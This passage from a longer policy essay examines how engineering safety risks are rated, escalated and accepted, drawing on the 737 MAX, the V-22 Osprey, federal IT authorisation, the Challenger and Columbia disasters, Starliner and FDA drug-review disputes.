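Suppose an engineer believes that the chance of an accident is either 1 in 400 or 1 in 4,000, and considers the two equally likely. If she has to give a single figure, she might choose a typical value in between, such as 1 in 1,260, which is the same ratio away from each. That would rate the risk as "serious". But the average of the two chances is about 1 in 730, which would rate it as "high". The average is a better guide to how many people will die, because the bad case would produce ten times as many accidents as the good one. If assessors reported averages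 instead of typical values, many poorly understood hazards would move up a level without any special rule.

The standard does have a special rule for software. According to the standard, the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be estimated from past data. The amount of analysis and testing engineers must do depends instead on how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has. Software that could kill someone, and that acts without anyone being able to intervene, needs analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code, as well as in-depth safety testing.

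If the programme leaves any of that work undone, it must record the software's contribution to the risk as high. The programme manager can then pay for the missing work or prepare a formal case for the acquisition executive, the only person who can accept a high risk. For software with less control or less severe consequences, unfinished work counts as a serious, medium or low risk. Uncertainty about the software can therefore move the decision to a more senior official, and the programme can move it back down by finding out more.

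Nearly everything about a new system is uncertain, so an acquisition executive who received all the poorly understood hazards would soon be approving them on trust, as overloaded superiors tend to do. Assessors who wanted to avoid escalation could also understate their uncertainty as easily as they could understate the probability.

A narrower rule would avoid most of the overload. A decision should go to a higher approver because of uncertainty when the accident could be catastrophic and the plausible range of probabilities crosses a line between approval levels in the matrix. If the probability of a fatal hazard could be anywhere from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200,000, every value in that range leads to the same approver, so sending the decision higher would gain little. If the range runs from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20,000, the acquisition executive should decide, or the programme should do enough testing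 to rule out the worse figures. Someone who does not work for the programme manager should set the range.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Civil aviation also rates failures by their consequences. Under US certification guidance, a manufacturer must show that a "major" failure will happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one about once in 10 million, and a "catastrophic" one about once in a billion. A lower rating therefore requires much less proof, and two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX showed how much can depend on who assigns the rating.

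The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees check designs on its behalf, because it has too few specialists to check everything itself and the people who designed an aircraft usually know it best. From 2009, the FAA delegated this authority to Boeing as an organisation. Boeing chose the employees who acted for the FAA and continued to pay and manage them.

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which made its nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Its engineers rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major" because they assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. With that rating, Boeing could let MCAS depend on a single sensor.

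Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres and limited each movement of the stabiliser to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 it extended MCAS to low speeds, where the software could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, and could do so again after the pilots had corrected it. Boeing kept the software's rating at "major" after this change.

Several people who needed to know about this change did not. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that the safety analysis Boeing gave the FAA still contained the old limit of 0.6 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that key FAA certification engineers did not know about the change, although some FAA flight-test staff did. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. That group left MCAS out of its report,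 and many pilots had never heard of the system.

Boeing also had evidence against its assumption about pilots. A House committee's 2020 investigation found that in a 2012 simulator session, one of the company's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. The company had a large stake in keeping the MAX similar to older 737s, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a rebate of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training.

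In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, and a Lion Air flight crashed, killing all 189 people aboard. The FAA then estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people.

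A committee that advised the Transportation Department in January 2020 considered the delegation system sound. The FAA could hardly have hired enough engineers to repeat all of Boeing's work, and many of Boeing's delegated engineers did their jobs well. But the MAX case is strong evidence against letting the same company estimate the danger, use that estimate to determine how much proof it must provide, and decide what to tell the regulator when the design changes.

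Congress addressed some of this in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it, and manufacturers may not interfere with their work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including changes to systems like MCAS. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has itself checked the assumptions about how people will behave. This last requirement bears most directly on the MAX, where the rating depended on an assumption about pilots.

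The FAA has since returned some work to Boeing. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's delegation for three years, and that September it let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Boeing and FAA inspectors issue the certificates in alternate weeks, which lets the FAA compare Boeing's results with its own. An airworthiness certificate confirms that one finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. Deciding whether to issue one is much more routine than rating a new kind of software.

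### Serious risks that stay open for years

An accurate risk rating can still leave people in danger if nobody acts on it. The V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft that tilts its rotors to take off like a helicopter and cruise like an aeroplane, had four fatal crashes from 2022 to 2023, killing 20 service members. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, and Naval Air Systems Command, the Navy organisation responsible for its aircraft, each published a review of the Osprey on 12 December 2025.

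Moldafsky's *Osprey Aircraft* (2026), testimony to Congress on GAO's findings, reports that the programme had carried out 79 safety risk assessments since 2010. It had closed 45 by putting fixes or new procedures in place and accepting the residual risk. The other 34 were unresolved in June 2025. Six of those were general hazards of military flying, such as bird strikes, which the programme had accepted for the life of the aircraft. The median age of the remaining 28 was about nine years. GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) adds that 17 of them had been unresolved for six to 14 years.

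The Navy found 12 unresolved hazards that were catastrophic in severity and remote in likelihood, which makes them serious risks. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that no other Navy aircraft had as many. Six of the 12 had already happened in flight, 74 times in all, and three of those events were catastrophic. Another 16 unresolved hazards were catastrophic but improbable. GAO counted only eight serious risks among the 34, according to Air Force Times (2025). The Navy's list includes some risks that the programme had already reduced and accepted, which may explain part of the difference.

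Defense One's *New GAO, Navy reports warn of serious V-22 Osprey safety risks* (2025) states that over four years, seven of the V-22's 12 accidents in the military's most severe class involved failures of parts that the programme had already identified as risks.

One of those risks was a clutch that could slip and suddenly re-engage, sending a surge of power through the aircraft. The programme first saw this in 2010 and rated it serious. It redesigned the clutch, ran tests and updated its guidance to pilots, but did not fully understand how the part failed. In June 2022, with the risk still rated serious, a clutch re-engaged on a flight in California and five Marines died in the crash. The programme had no effective protection against the worst outcome until 2023, when it limited how long the part could stay in service.

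One weakness of the matrix is that a programme can remove most of a risk without changing who must approve it. The Osprey's gears are an example. Impurities in the steel can cause them to crack, and the programme decided to switch to a purer steel. The Air Current reports that, according to a December 2024 assessment, the switch was expected to cut the risk by 85%, but not to below one catastrophic failure in a million flight hours. If the remaining 15% is still above that rate, the original risk must have been more than about one in 150,000. Both rates fall in the "remote" band, which covers a thousandfold range, so the risk stays in the same square with the same approver. Defense One reports that full fixes for the gearbox will take until 2034.

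Some of the people exposed to the gear risk knew little about it. Eight airmen died off Japan in November 2023 when a gearbox failed. Moldafsky testified that, according to the accident investigation, the programme office had not communicated its earlier risk assessments of the gearbox, which limited each service's chance to change its training and guidance. Under the instruction, the approvers in a joint programme are in the lead service, although crews from the other services fly the same aircraft. The Navy's review noted that the three services that fly the Osprey differ in how much risk they tolerate. Consent from one users' representative does little for crews in another service who have not been told about the risk.

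Other dangers never reached the matrix. Osprey units had named overstretched maintenance crews and inexperienced aircrew among their top safety concerns, but the programme office treated these as outside its scope because each service manages its own people. Since they were not analysed as risks, nobody had to accept them. A system that rates only equipment will miss much of the danger, because human error during operations made up 138 of the 242 causes that investigators reported for serious accidents, compared with 73 for equipment failures.

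The matrix also rates hazards one at a time, so nobody has to rate their combined risk. A programme executive officer can accept twelve fatal hazards, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, as serious risks, although their combined probability is about 1 in 830, which the matrix would rate as high. The Navy's review found that its aviation command "does not regularly revisit" airworthiness certifications to account for risk that has accumulated since they were issued. The review also reported that the Osprey's overall risk had been growing since the aircraft entered service.

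Laird (2025), in *Putting the Osprey in the Dock*, defends the aircraft. He argues that its long-run accident record is near the middle for US military aircraft, and blames rising accident rates across several fleets on thin resources, weaker training and strained maintenance. In its slides, the U.S. Marine Corps credits the programme with eliminating 29 catastrophic risks since 2006. GAO counted a broader set of serious accidents over the ten years to 2024 and found that the Osprey generally did worse than other aircraft. The Air Force flies only about 50 Ospreys, so a few accidents can change its accident rate sharply. Laird may be right that the Osprey is less of an outlier than its reputation suggests, but that would not explain why known hazards stayed unresolved for a decade.

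Officials told GAO that the engineering was difficult and that funding priorities kept shifting. That explains part of the problem, but the programme also had no continuing process for reviewing its plans to reduce each risk. At the Defense Department, programme executive officers in naval aviation now review all their programmes' risks every year, and crews get an annual briefing on the risks that remain open. GAO's five recommendations, including one for clear responsibility for resolving known risks, were all still open in July 2026.

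An expiry date would put more pressure on the approver. If each acceptance of a serious risk lapsed after two years, the official would have to sign again, knowing about any accidents and delays since the last signature. Without an expiry date, an official who accepts a risk temporarily while engineers work on a fix can end up accepting it for the life of the aircraft.

### The authorizing official

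Government computer security already uses expiry dates and avoids the boundary problem. Agencies rate each system as low, moderate or high according to how much harm a breach could do. The rating determines which safeguards the system needs, but a senior official, called the *authorizing official* in the NIST framework, has to sign whatever the rating. An assessor therefore cannot send the decision to someone junior by underestimating the probability of an attack.

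The official receives a file with a description of the safeguards, the assessors' report on how well they work, and a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them. The official can refuse to authorise the system or authorise it with conditions, usually for a limited period. The official can delegate only the preparation and the negotiations with the system's owners to a representative.

Having to sign does not help officials judge the assessors' report. They can insist that the assessors be independent of the people who built the system, and they can ask which weaknesses would do the most harm, but otherwise they rely on what they are told. Since every system needs a senior signature, an official at a large agency may also have to sign for a great many systems.

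The requirement can fail more simply, when a system keeps running without a valid signature. In November 2014 the inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management, which holds records on federal employees, reported that 11 of the 21 systems due for authorisation that year were running without a valid one. The inspector general recommended that the agency consider shutting them down. The agency kept them running, and in April 2015 its chief information officer extended the expired authorisations with a memo. Over roughly the same period, attackers stole background-investigation records on about 21.5 million people from the agency. A signature would not have kept them out, but a proper authorisation would have required somebody to test the safeguards first.

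For cloud services, agencies' authorizing officials also rely on FedRAMP, a federal programme that reviews each service once so that officials don't have to start from nothing. The cloud company normally hires and pays the outside assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to please the company. FedRAMP's own reviewers are supposed to catch what the assessor misses.

In March 2026 ProPublica reported on how this worked for GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for agencies and contractors that handle sensitive information. FedRAMP's reviewers had spent years asking Microsoft to document how the service protected data. In late 2024 they concluded they still had too little documentation to be confident about its security. FedRAMP authorised it anyway and warned agencies about what remained unknown.

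Agencies could use GCC High during the review, and by the end it had spread across the government. Refusing it would have meant moving all those users elsewhere. NASA's leaders had a similar problem because technicians had already attached the heat shield to the capsule. The reviewers' doubts did reach the people who decided, but by then it had become very difficult to refuse. FedRAMP could have made refusal easier by barring new agencies from the service until Microsoft produced the documents.

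## Getting engineers' doubts to the people who decide

FedRAMP's reviewers at least got their doubts to the people who decided. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, recommended against launching Challenger the next morning. NASA's top launch officials never heard about the recommendation. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, and then changed its rules on who must agree before people fly. In 2024 it had to apply those rules to Boeing's Starliner capsule.

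### The night before Challenger

Each booster came in segments, and pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. On several earlier flights, gas had eroded the first ring or leaked past it. Cold stiffens rubber, so a cold ring takes longer to fill the gap. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared sealing a joint with a cold ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

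On the coldest earlier launch, in January 1985, the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C), and engineers found black soot between them afterwards. Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time on 28 January 1986.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident used testimony to reconstruct what happened next. Approval passed through four levels. Contractors certified their own hardware to project managers, and the managers for the boosters worked at NASA's Marshall centre in Alabama. Above the project managers was Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, and above him was Jesse Moore, NASA's head of space flight.

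In a first call that afternoon, Thiokol said the launch should wait. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, took this as a recommendation to delay and urged his boss, Stanley Reinartz, to alert Aldrich. Reinartz thought Thiokol was only raising questions. He later confirmed that the decision not to pass the matter up was his.

A second call began at 8:45 p.m., with 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project for NASA, argued that the second ring would seal if the first was slow. He also objected that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. Somebody pointed out that soot had also leaked past a ring at 75°F. Boisjoly couldn't put a number on his concern when people on the call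 asked him to. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

Thiokol still opposed the launch when it asked for five minutes off the line, and it took about thirty. Jerald Mason, its senior manager in Utah, said that they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly showed photographs of the soot and his colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint, but each stopped when he saw that he wasn't getting through. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without polling the engineers.

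Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Around half an hour later he and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich, the person who most needed to know about the dispute. They told him that NASA might lose some of the boosters' parachutes in rough seas, but did not mention the O-rings. At 5 a.m. they told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that some people at Thiokol had been worried about the weather but that everybody now agreed. Lucas was outside the launch chain and told nobody above him.

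Mulloy defended his silence by saying that the launch broke no rule about joint temperature and needed no waiver, and that projects settle many problems without telling the programme manager. He was right that a programme manager can't hear about everything, but this problem concerned a joint whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and the contractor's managers had overruled their own engineers without any new test. In July 1985, Marshall had also placed a formal constraint on launches because of O-ring damage, and Mulloy had waived it for six flights in a row. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew of the constraint or the waivers.

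The Presidential Commission concluded that the decision-makers very probably would not have launched if they had known all the facts. Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that he would have waited for the temperature to reach 53°F. Witnesses are more likely to say such things after a disaster, and another episode from the morning of the launch gives some reason to doubt that they would have waited.

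Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, worried that ice on the launch tower could damage the heat-resistant tiles. Rocco Petrone, who headed Rockwell's shuttle division, told his staff to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought it unsafe to launch. At the 9 a.m. meeting, with Aldrich in the room, a Rockwell vice president said that the company "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". NASA's own engineers had calculated that falling ice would miss the orbiter. Aldrich remembered hearing of a small extra risk that nobody could quantify. He noticed that Rockwell had not asked him to stop, and he approved the launch. The ice did not cause the accident, but Aldrich had heard a contractor's doubt directly and had not taken it as a no.

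In both disputes, the doubters had to prove that the launch was dangerous, a reversal of the usual requirement to prove that it was safe. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," Lund testified. Damaged seals had not brought down any earlier flight, so no engineer could prove that they would bring down this one.

### When engineers get used to the damage

In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that engineers at Thiokol and Marshall had themselves accepted seal damage on one flight after another. She disputed the popular story of reckless managers and wise engineers. The original design did not allow for hot gas reaching the rings. When gas did reach them, engineers studied the damage, calculated that a ring could lose more material and still seal, and judged the risk acceptable. They then compared the next case of damage with the previous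 one instead of with the design. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*, in which people come to treat a departure from the design as normal because nothing terrible has followed.

Boisjoly's testimony fits her account. One of the charts he showed that night came unchanged from an earlier briefing and explained why it was reasonable to keep flying. He was reassured by tests in which the second ring kept its seal during the first 170 milliseconds of ignition. On 27 January, he was alarmed that cold might slow the rings beyond that point. Some Thiokol engineers had been growing worried and frustrated for months. But the booster project did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it sent Aldrich no anomaly reports about it.

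The engineers also missed the best evidence in their own records. On the call, people compared only the flights that had damage, and temperature seemed to make little difference among them. Investigators later added the flights without damage. Three of about 20 flights with O-rings at 66°F or warmer had damage, compared with all four of the colder flights. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four of the coldest flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been less than 1 in 200. Choosing the dividing line in hindsight makes this evidence look a little stronger than it is, but it is still strong. Boisjoly could not supply a number like this when people asked him for one. Even if Aldrich had been on the call, he would have heard a weaker case than the data supported.

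Being close to the evidence therefore gave only partial protection. If NASA had let Thiokol's engineers decide, they would have stopped this launch but would probably have approved most of the earlier flights with damaged seals.

### Columbia and the missing photographs

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off Columbia's fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing, making a hole in its heat protection. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day. On 1 February, hot gas entered through the hole as Columbia returned to Earth, and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people aboard.

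The films did not show the damage, so engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), they prompted three separate requests. On 22 January the military began planning to take the pictures. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked several senior colleagues whether they had a "requirement" for the pictures, and they said no. She did not ask the engineers who were analysing the strike, and NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it.

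A manager at the shuttle's main contractor had told the engineers that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need". When investigators later asked what that meant, most of the engineers shrugged. They needed the pictures to assess the damage, but had to show that it was serious before NASA would seek them.

Ham had some reasons for not pursuing pictures. Turning the shuttle to face the cameras would have interrupted experiments, earlier pictures had been poor, and she believed that nothing could be done about serious damage anyway. But nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good the military's pictures could be, and nobody tried to find out. At the board's request, NASA later studied whether it could have saved the crew. It found that the crew could have lasted until 15 February by rationing supplies, and that another shuttle, Atlantis, could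 have been ready by 10 February. A rescue would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had established the damage before the seventh day of the flight. The first request for pictures came on the second day, but NASA cancelled the effort to get them on the seventh, when the time to establish the damage had nearly run out.

Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who helped lead the analysis, wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible". He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he didn't want to jump the chain of command. His earlier request had gone through the engineering department instead of the mission's own channel, so managers thought it was something engineers would like to have rather than an urgent need.

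The analysis reached decision-makers without the engineers' doubts. Engineers had used a model called Crater to predict how deeply the foam would penetrate the shuttle's tiles, and it predicted a hole deeper than the tiles were thick. They discounted this result because Crater usually overestimated damage and did not account for the tough layer at the bottom of each tile. But they believed the foam was 640 times larger than the pieces used to calibrate the model (the board later put it at 400 times), so nobody knew whether Crater would overestimate the damage here too.

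In the title of their key slide, they wrote that test data indicated "conservatism", which a manager would read as a margin of safety. They put the difference in size on the last line, as two volumes, 1,920 cubic inches and 3 cubic inches, without giving the ratio. Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of information, suggested that a better title would have called the models irrelevant.

On the morning of 24 January, the engineers spent 40 minutes presenting their slides to a support team. An hour later the team's manager, Don McCormack, summarised the briefing for Ham's team in about three minutes, without the slides. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the foam and where it had hit. Ham asked whether the damage would mean only replacing some tiles after landing, and McCormack agreed. The official minutes did not include the foam strike. This kind of uncertainty absorption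 can happen without anyone being dishonest.

However, the engineers themselves told managers that their analysis did not show a danger to the flight, and Rocha wrote the same on 26 January. An approver who was told only this conclusion, even accurately, would not have learned that it rested on a model used far outside its range, or that the engineers still wanted a photograph to check it.

On 29 January William Readdy, NASA's head of space flight, who outranked Ham, discussed an offer of military pictures. Because Ham's team had concluded that there was no danger, he accepted only on condition that taking them did not interfere with other work, and nobody took any.

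NASA had also come to see foam loss as normal. Foam had come off the same part of the tank on about one in ten flights with usable pictures. Two flights before Columbia's last, a piece struck one of the boosters, and NASA cleared the next flight without explaining why the foam had come off. During Columbia's flight, Ham looked up the argument for that clearance and called it "lousy" in an email.

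### The rule NASA adopted after Columbia

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that one programme controlled the shuttle's schedule, budget, safety and exceptions to technical rules. It recommended an independent technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority would grant exceptions to the technical rules. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and check for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch.

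NASA responded by setting up the technical authorities for engineering, safety and health who concurred in the Artemis II decision. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, they carry out the board's recommendation and cover all space flight programmes, whereas the board had considered only the shuttle. Under the rule NASA settled on, a manager can accept a risk to people only if these authorities concur and the people exposed, or their representatives, consent.

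A booster manager in Mulloy's position could no longer settle such a dispute within his own project, because he would need agreement from an engineer who did not answer to him for cost and schedule. NASA (2023) adds, in slides for engineers at its Goddard centre, that a technical authority should give the engineering community's response even if it differs from their own view. That instruction would have made it harder for Lund to switch from judging as an engineer to judging as a manager.

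The separation is incomplete. NASA's *Technical Authority Process*, an older set of guidance slides, let an engineer hold this authority while also serving as a project's systems engineering manager, and in some cases required the project manager to agree to the appointment. The slides also cite the principle that people cannot grade their own work, but someone with both jobs could come close to doing so. Thiokol's experience suggests that an engineering title doesn't protect someone who also has to think about the customer.

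Consent depends on what people know. The Presidential Commission thought that NASA should have told Challenger's crew about the ice, which would have made their emergency escape route dangerous. A flight director told Columbia's commander and pilot about the foam, mainly so that a reporter's question wouldn't surprise them. He wrote that it was otherwise "not even worth mentioning" and that there was no concern about their return. If the crew had formally consented after reading only that, their consent would have meant little. An astronaut who refuses may also lose a seat that others want, which is one reason to involve a spokesperson who is not on the flight.

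### Filing a formal dissent

A technical authority may agree with the manager when an engineer lower down does not. For that case NASA has a process now called *formal dissent*. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, which uses the older name, defines a dissent as a disagreement that someone considers important enough for higher management to review, and specifically asks to have recorded. Under NASA's project management rules, it works like this:

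1. The engineer first tries to resolve the issue with the people directly involved.
2. If that fails, the engineer can accept the decision and support it fully, or can dissent formally.
3. The two sides write a joint memo with the facts they agree on, each side's position and reasons, and what each recommends. If time is short, they can present this orally and write it up afterwards.
4. They send the memo to the next level of management, and to the technical authority at that level if the issue involves one. They also notify the level above.
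5. The manager at the next level decides, and sends the decision to the dissenter and the managers already notified. It goes into the project's records.
6. A dissenter who is still unsatisfied can appeal one level at a time, as far as the NASA Administrator.

Filing a dissent does not automatically stop the work. When a manager and a technical authority disagree, they should resolve the matter before proceeding if possible. Otherwise, the manager may proceed while it is unresolved, but must first inform the next level up.

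The fourth step would have stopped Reinartz from keeping the dispute at Marshall, because a memo would already have gone to the level above him. Writing down the agreed facts about the O-rings in the joint memo would also have forced both sides to list the flights, and somebody might have noticed that the warm ones were mostly undamaged.

But the process begins only when somebody asks for it. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, might have used it, because he kept arguing for a delay after the second call ended. The NASA managers told him that it was not his concern and that they would pass on his points as advice. Boisjoly probably would not have used it. He testified that he had had his say and that management had a right to decide. Rocha believed that even sending an email would be jumping the chain of command. When Reinartz asked over the telephone whether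 anyone objected, nobody answered, which shows how little an approver learns from that question. It would be better to ask the lead engineers by name what they first recommended, whether the recommendation has changed, and what new evidence changed it.

### Starliner

In June 2024, several thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it carried the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station on its first crewed flight. Aerospace America reports that the test flight, planned for eight days, stretched to months while NASA and Boeing fired the thrusters in orbit and tested others on the ground. The ground tests suggested that heat was making a seal swell and restrict the flow of propellant.

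Boeing trusted its model of how the thrusters would behave during the return, and said publicly that Starliner could bring the crew home safely. NASA's engineers thought the model was too uncertain. In August, NASA moved the decision to an agency-level review, above the programme that managed Starliner, and its leaders chose to bring the capsule back without the crew. It landed safely in September. Wilmore and Williams returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

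The safe landing does not show that Boeing was right, any more than Artemis II's return showed that its heat shield was a good risk. NASA's leaders did not know the odds and had a safer option. This time the doubters did not have to prove that the thrusters would fail. They also had two months to gather evidence, compared with Boisjoly's one evening, as well as access to NASA's own tests and another spacecraft that could bring the crew home.

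The decision to launch a crew in the first place looks worse. In February 2026 NASA released an independent investigation of the flight and reclassified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category (NASASpaceflight, 2026). SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* counts the failure to classify it that way at the time among the leadership's mistakes. NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman said the capsule had engineering faults but the most troubling failure was in decision-making and leadership at both Boeing and NASA. According to Michigan Public, the investigators described the leadership as "overly risk-tolerant" and found that trust between the two organisations had eroded.

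Some of the reasons are familiar. The investigators found that NASA's wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts at times overrode technical concerns. Starliner had also had problems on uncrewed flights in 2019 and 2022. Isaacman, quoted in The Space Review, said the investigations of those flights had either not reached the root causes or not done enough to address them. NASA then put people aboard, much as it had kept flying shuttles despite damaged seals and loose foam.

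Technical authorities also can't do much with the right to object if they lack the contractor's data. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) lists NASA's hands-off oversight of Boeing among the root causes, because it left the agency without the knowledge it needed to certify the capsule. By then, NASA had required technical concurrence and crew consent for well over a decade. According to NASA, engineers were still working on the technical root cause in 2026.

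### A higher approver or a better channel?

Challenger and Columbia are mostly evidence for a better channel between engineers and the people who decide. Moore and Aldrich were already senior enough to stop the Challenger launch. Requiring the Administrator's signature as well would have added another official who had not heard about the O-rings. In practice, authority had passed to managers at Marshall and Thiokol, who decided what the people above them would hear. In Columbia's case, a more senior official considered the question of the pictures but deferred to the team below him.

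The Starliner case gives some support to moving decisions to a higher level. The programme's managers had a stake in getting the capsule certified, and the review moved the decision from them to NASA's top leaders. Those leaders also wanted a second spacecraft, so they too had a stake in certification, though a weaker one. It probably mattered more that they received the engineers' disagreement along with the test results, and that they could wait.

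A sensible rule is to send a decision higher up when the assessors and the manager disagree, or when the assessors change their recommendation without new evidence. The engineers who first objected should present their case themselves. Sending every serious risk to the top would not work because there are too many. By 2003 the shuttle had 3,233 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy it and kill the crew, and more than a third of these had not been reviewed in ten years. Under this rule, Boisjoly and Thompson would have spoken to Aldrich by telephone on 27 January 1986. He might still have launched, as he did despite Rockwell's worries about the ice, but he would have had a clear recommendation against it from the people who knew the joint best.

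This kind of trigger does nothing when everyone agrees, and most engineers and managers agreed about the earlier seal damage and the foam. Those cases need someone outside the programme who keeps comparing the damage with the original design and can insist on calling it an anomaly, even after twenty safe landings. The Columbia board wanted the technical authority to have that power, which may matter more than the right to concur just before a launch.

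## Settling disagreements between specialist reviewers and senior officials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines can be sold in the United States. Within 30 days of approving a new kind of drug, it must publish its scientists' reviews, including any that recommended rejection. Outsiders can read what the specialists thought and why a senior official overruled them, and some years later see how the drug turned out. NASA's internal disputes tend to become public only after something has gone wrong, so they give a poorer idea of how often the doubters are right.

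### Who reviews and who signs

A company sends the FDA its trial results, and a division that specialises in the disease reviews them with statisticians, pharmacologists and chemists from other parts of the agency. For a new drug, the director of the office above the division normally signs the decision. That office is part of the Office of New Drugs, which reports to the director of the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research. The center's director reports to the Commissioner, a political appointee who runs the agency. Vaccines and gene therapies go through a separate centre with its own director. The FDA can also ask a committee of outside experts to vote in public, but it doesn't have to follow the vote.

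Normally a company must show that its drug helps patients. For serious diseases, the FDA can instead grant *accelerated approval* based on a drug's effect on a *surrogate endpoint*, such as the amount of a protein in the muscles, if that effect is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit. No regulation defines "reasonably likely", so people who agree on every measurement can still disagree about whether a drug qualifies.

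FDA's *Summary Review* (2016), a file of memos about a muscular dystrophy drug called eteplirsen, describes how reviewers can appeal decisions. A reviewer who disagrees with a decision writes to the manager one level above whoever made it, receives a written answer, and can keep appealing in this way up to the centre director. If the consequences could be serious, the director can appoint an advisory panel, with one member from a list supplied by the dissenter and, if possible, one from outside the agency. The dissenter can then appeal to a board chaired by the FDA's chief scientist. In NASA's process, each higher manager reconsiders the decision itself, but the FDA's board checks only whether the centre listened to the dissenter and considered the evidence. The Commissioner then decides whether to send the matter back.

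For *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration* (2020), MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues read the files on all 174 new drugs that the agency approved from 2011 to 2015. They found recorded disagreements in 42, mostly about warnings, follow-up studies or which patients should get the drug. In 12 files (7% of the total), the disagreement was about whether to approve the drug. The FDA attached a follow-up study or a special safety programme to 11 of those 12 approvals.

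They did not check whether the 12 drugs turned out worse than the others. They also looked only at approvals, so they would have missed any drug that reviewers wanted to approve but a senior official blocked. A separate study, described in RAPS's *When FDA and advisory committees disagree*, compared the FDA's actions with its outside committees' votes at 27 meetings about safety measures, such as adding new warnings or withdrawing a product. The FDA departed from the committee's advice after 13 of the meetings, and was more lenient than the committee in 12 of those cases. That is a reason to watch for leniency, but it doesn't show who was right. The best evidence on who was right comes from a few cases that are well documented because people fought over them, so they may not be typical.

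### Eteplirsen

Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells from the strain of contracting. They lose the ability to walk, and most die young from heart or breathing failure. Eteplirsen, a drug made by Sarepta Therapeutics, lets the cells of about 13% of these boys make a shortened form of the protein.

The main trial had 12 patients. Four got a lower dose, four a higher dose and four a placebo, and after 24 weeks everybody got the drug. At 24 weeks the treated boys could not walk measurably further in six minutes than those on placebo. A 2013 paper nonetheless reported a large increase in dystrophin, which gave families great hope. When three pathologists re-read the images without knowing which samples were which, most of the increase disappeared. In 2016 the FDA had Sarepta measure dystrophin in muscle samples taken from 12 boys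 in a second trial, before treatment and after 48 weeks. It had risen by about 0.3% of the normal amount.

Everybody at the FDA accepted that this small rise in dystrophin was real. Ellis Unger, the office director who would normally have signed the decision, thought it far too small to help. Experts had suggested that a noticeable benefit would require at least about 10% of the normal amount. Enzymes can be effective in tiny amounts, but dystrophin is a structural protein, and Unger compared the effect to clearing a thirty-second of an inch from ten inches of snow. The boys' results didn't strengthen the case for the drug either. Of the five who had best kept their ability to walk, two had the most dystrophin in the trial and three had almost none. The review team unanimously recommended rejection.

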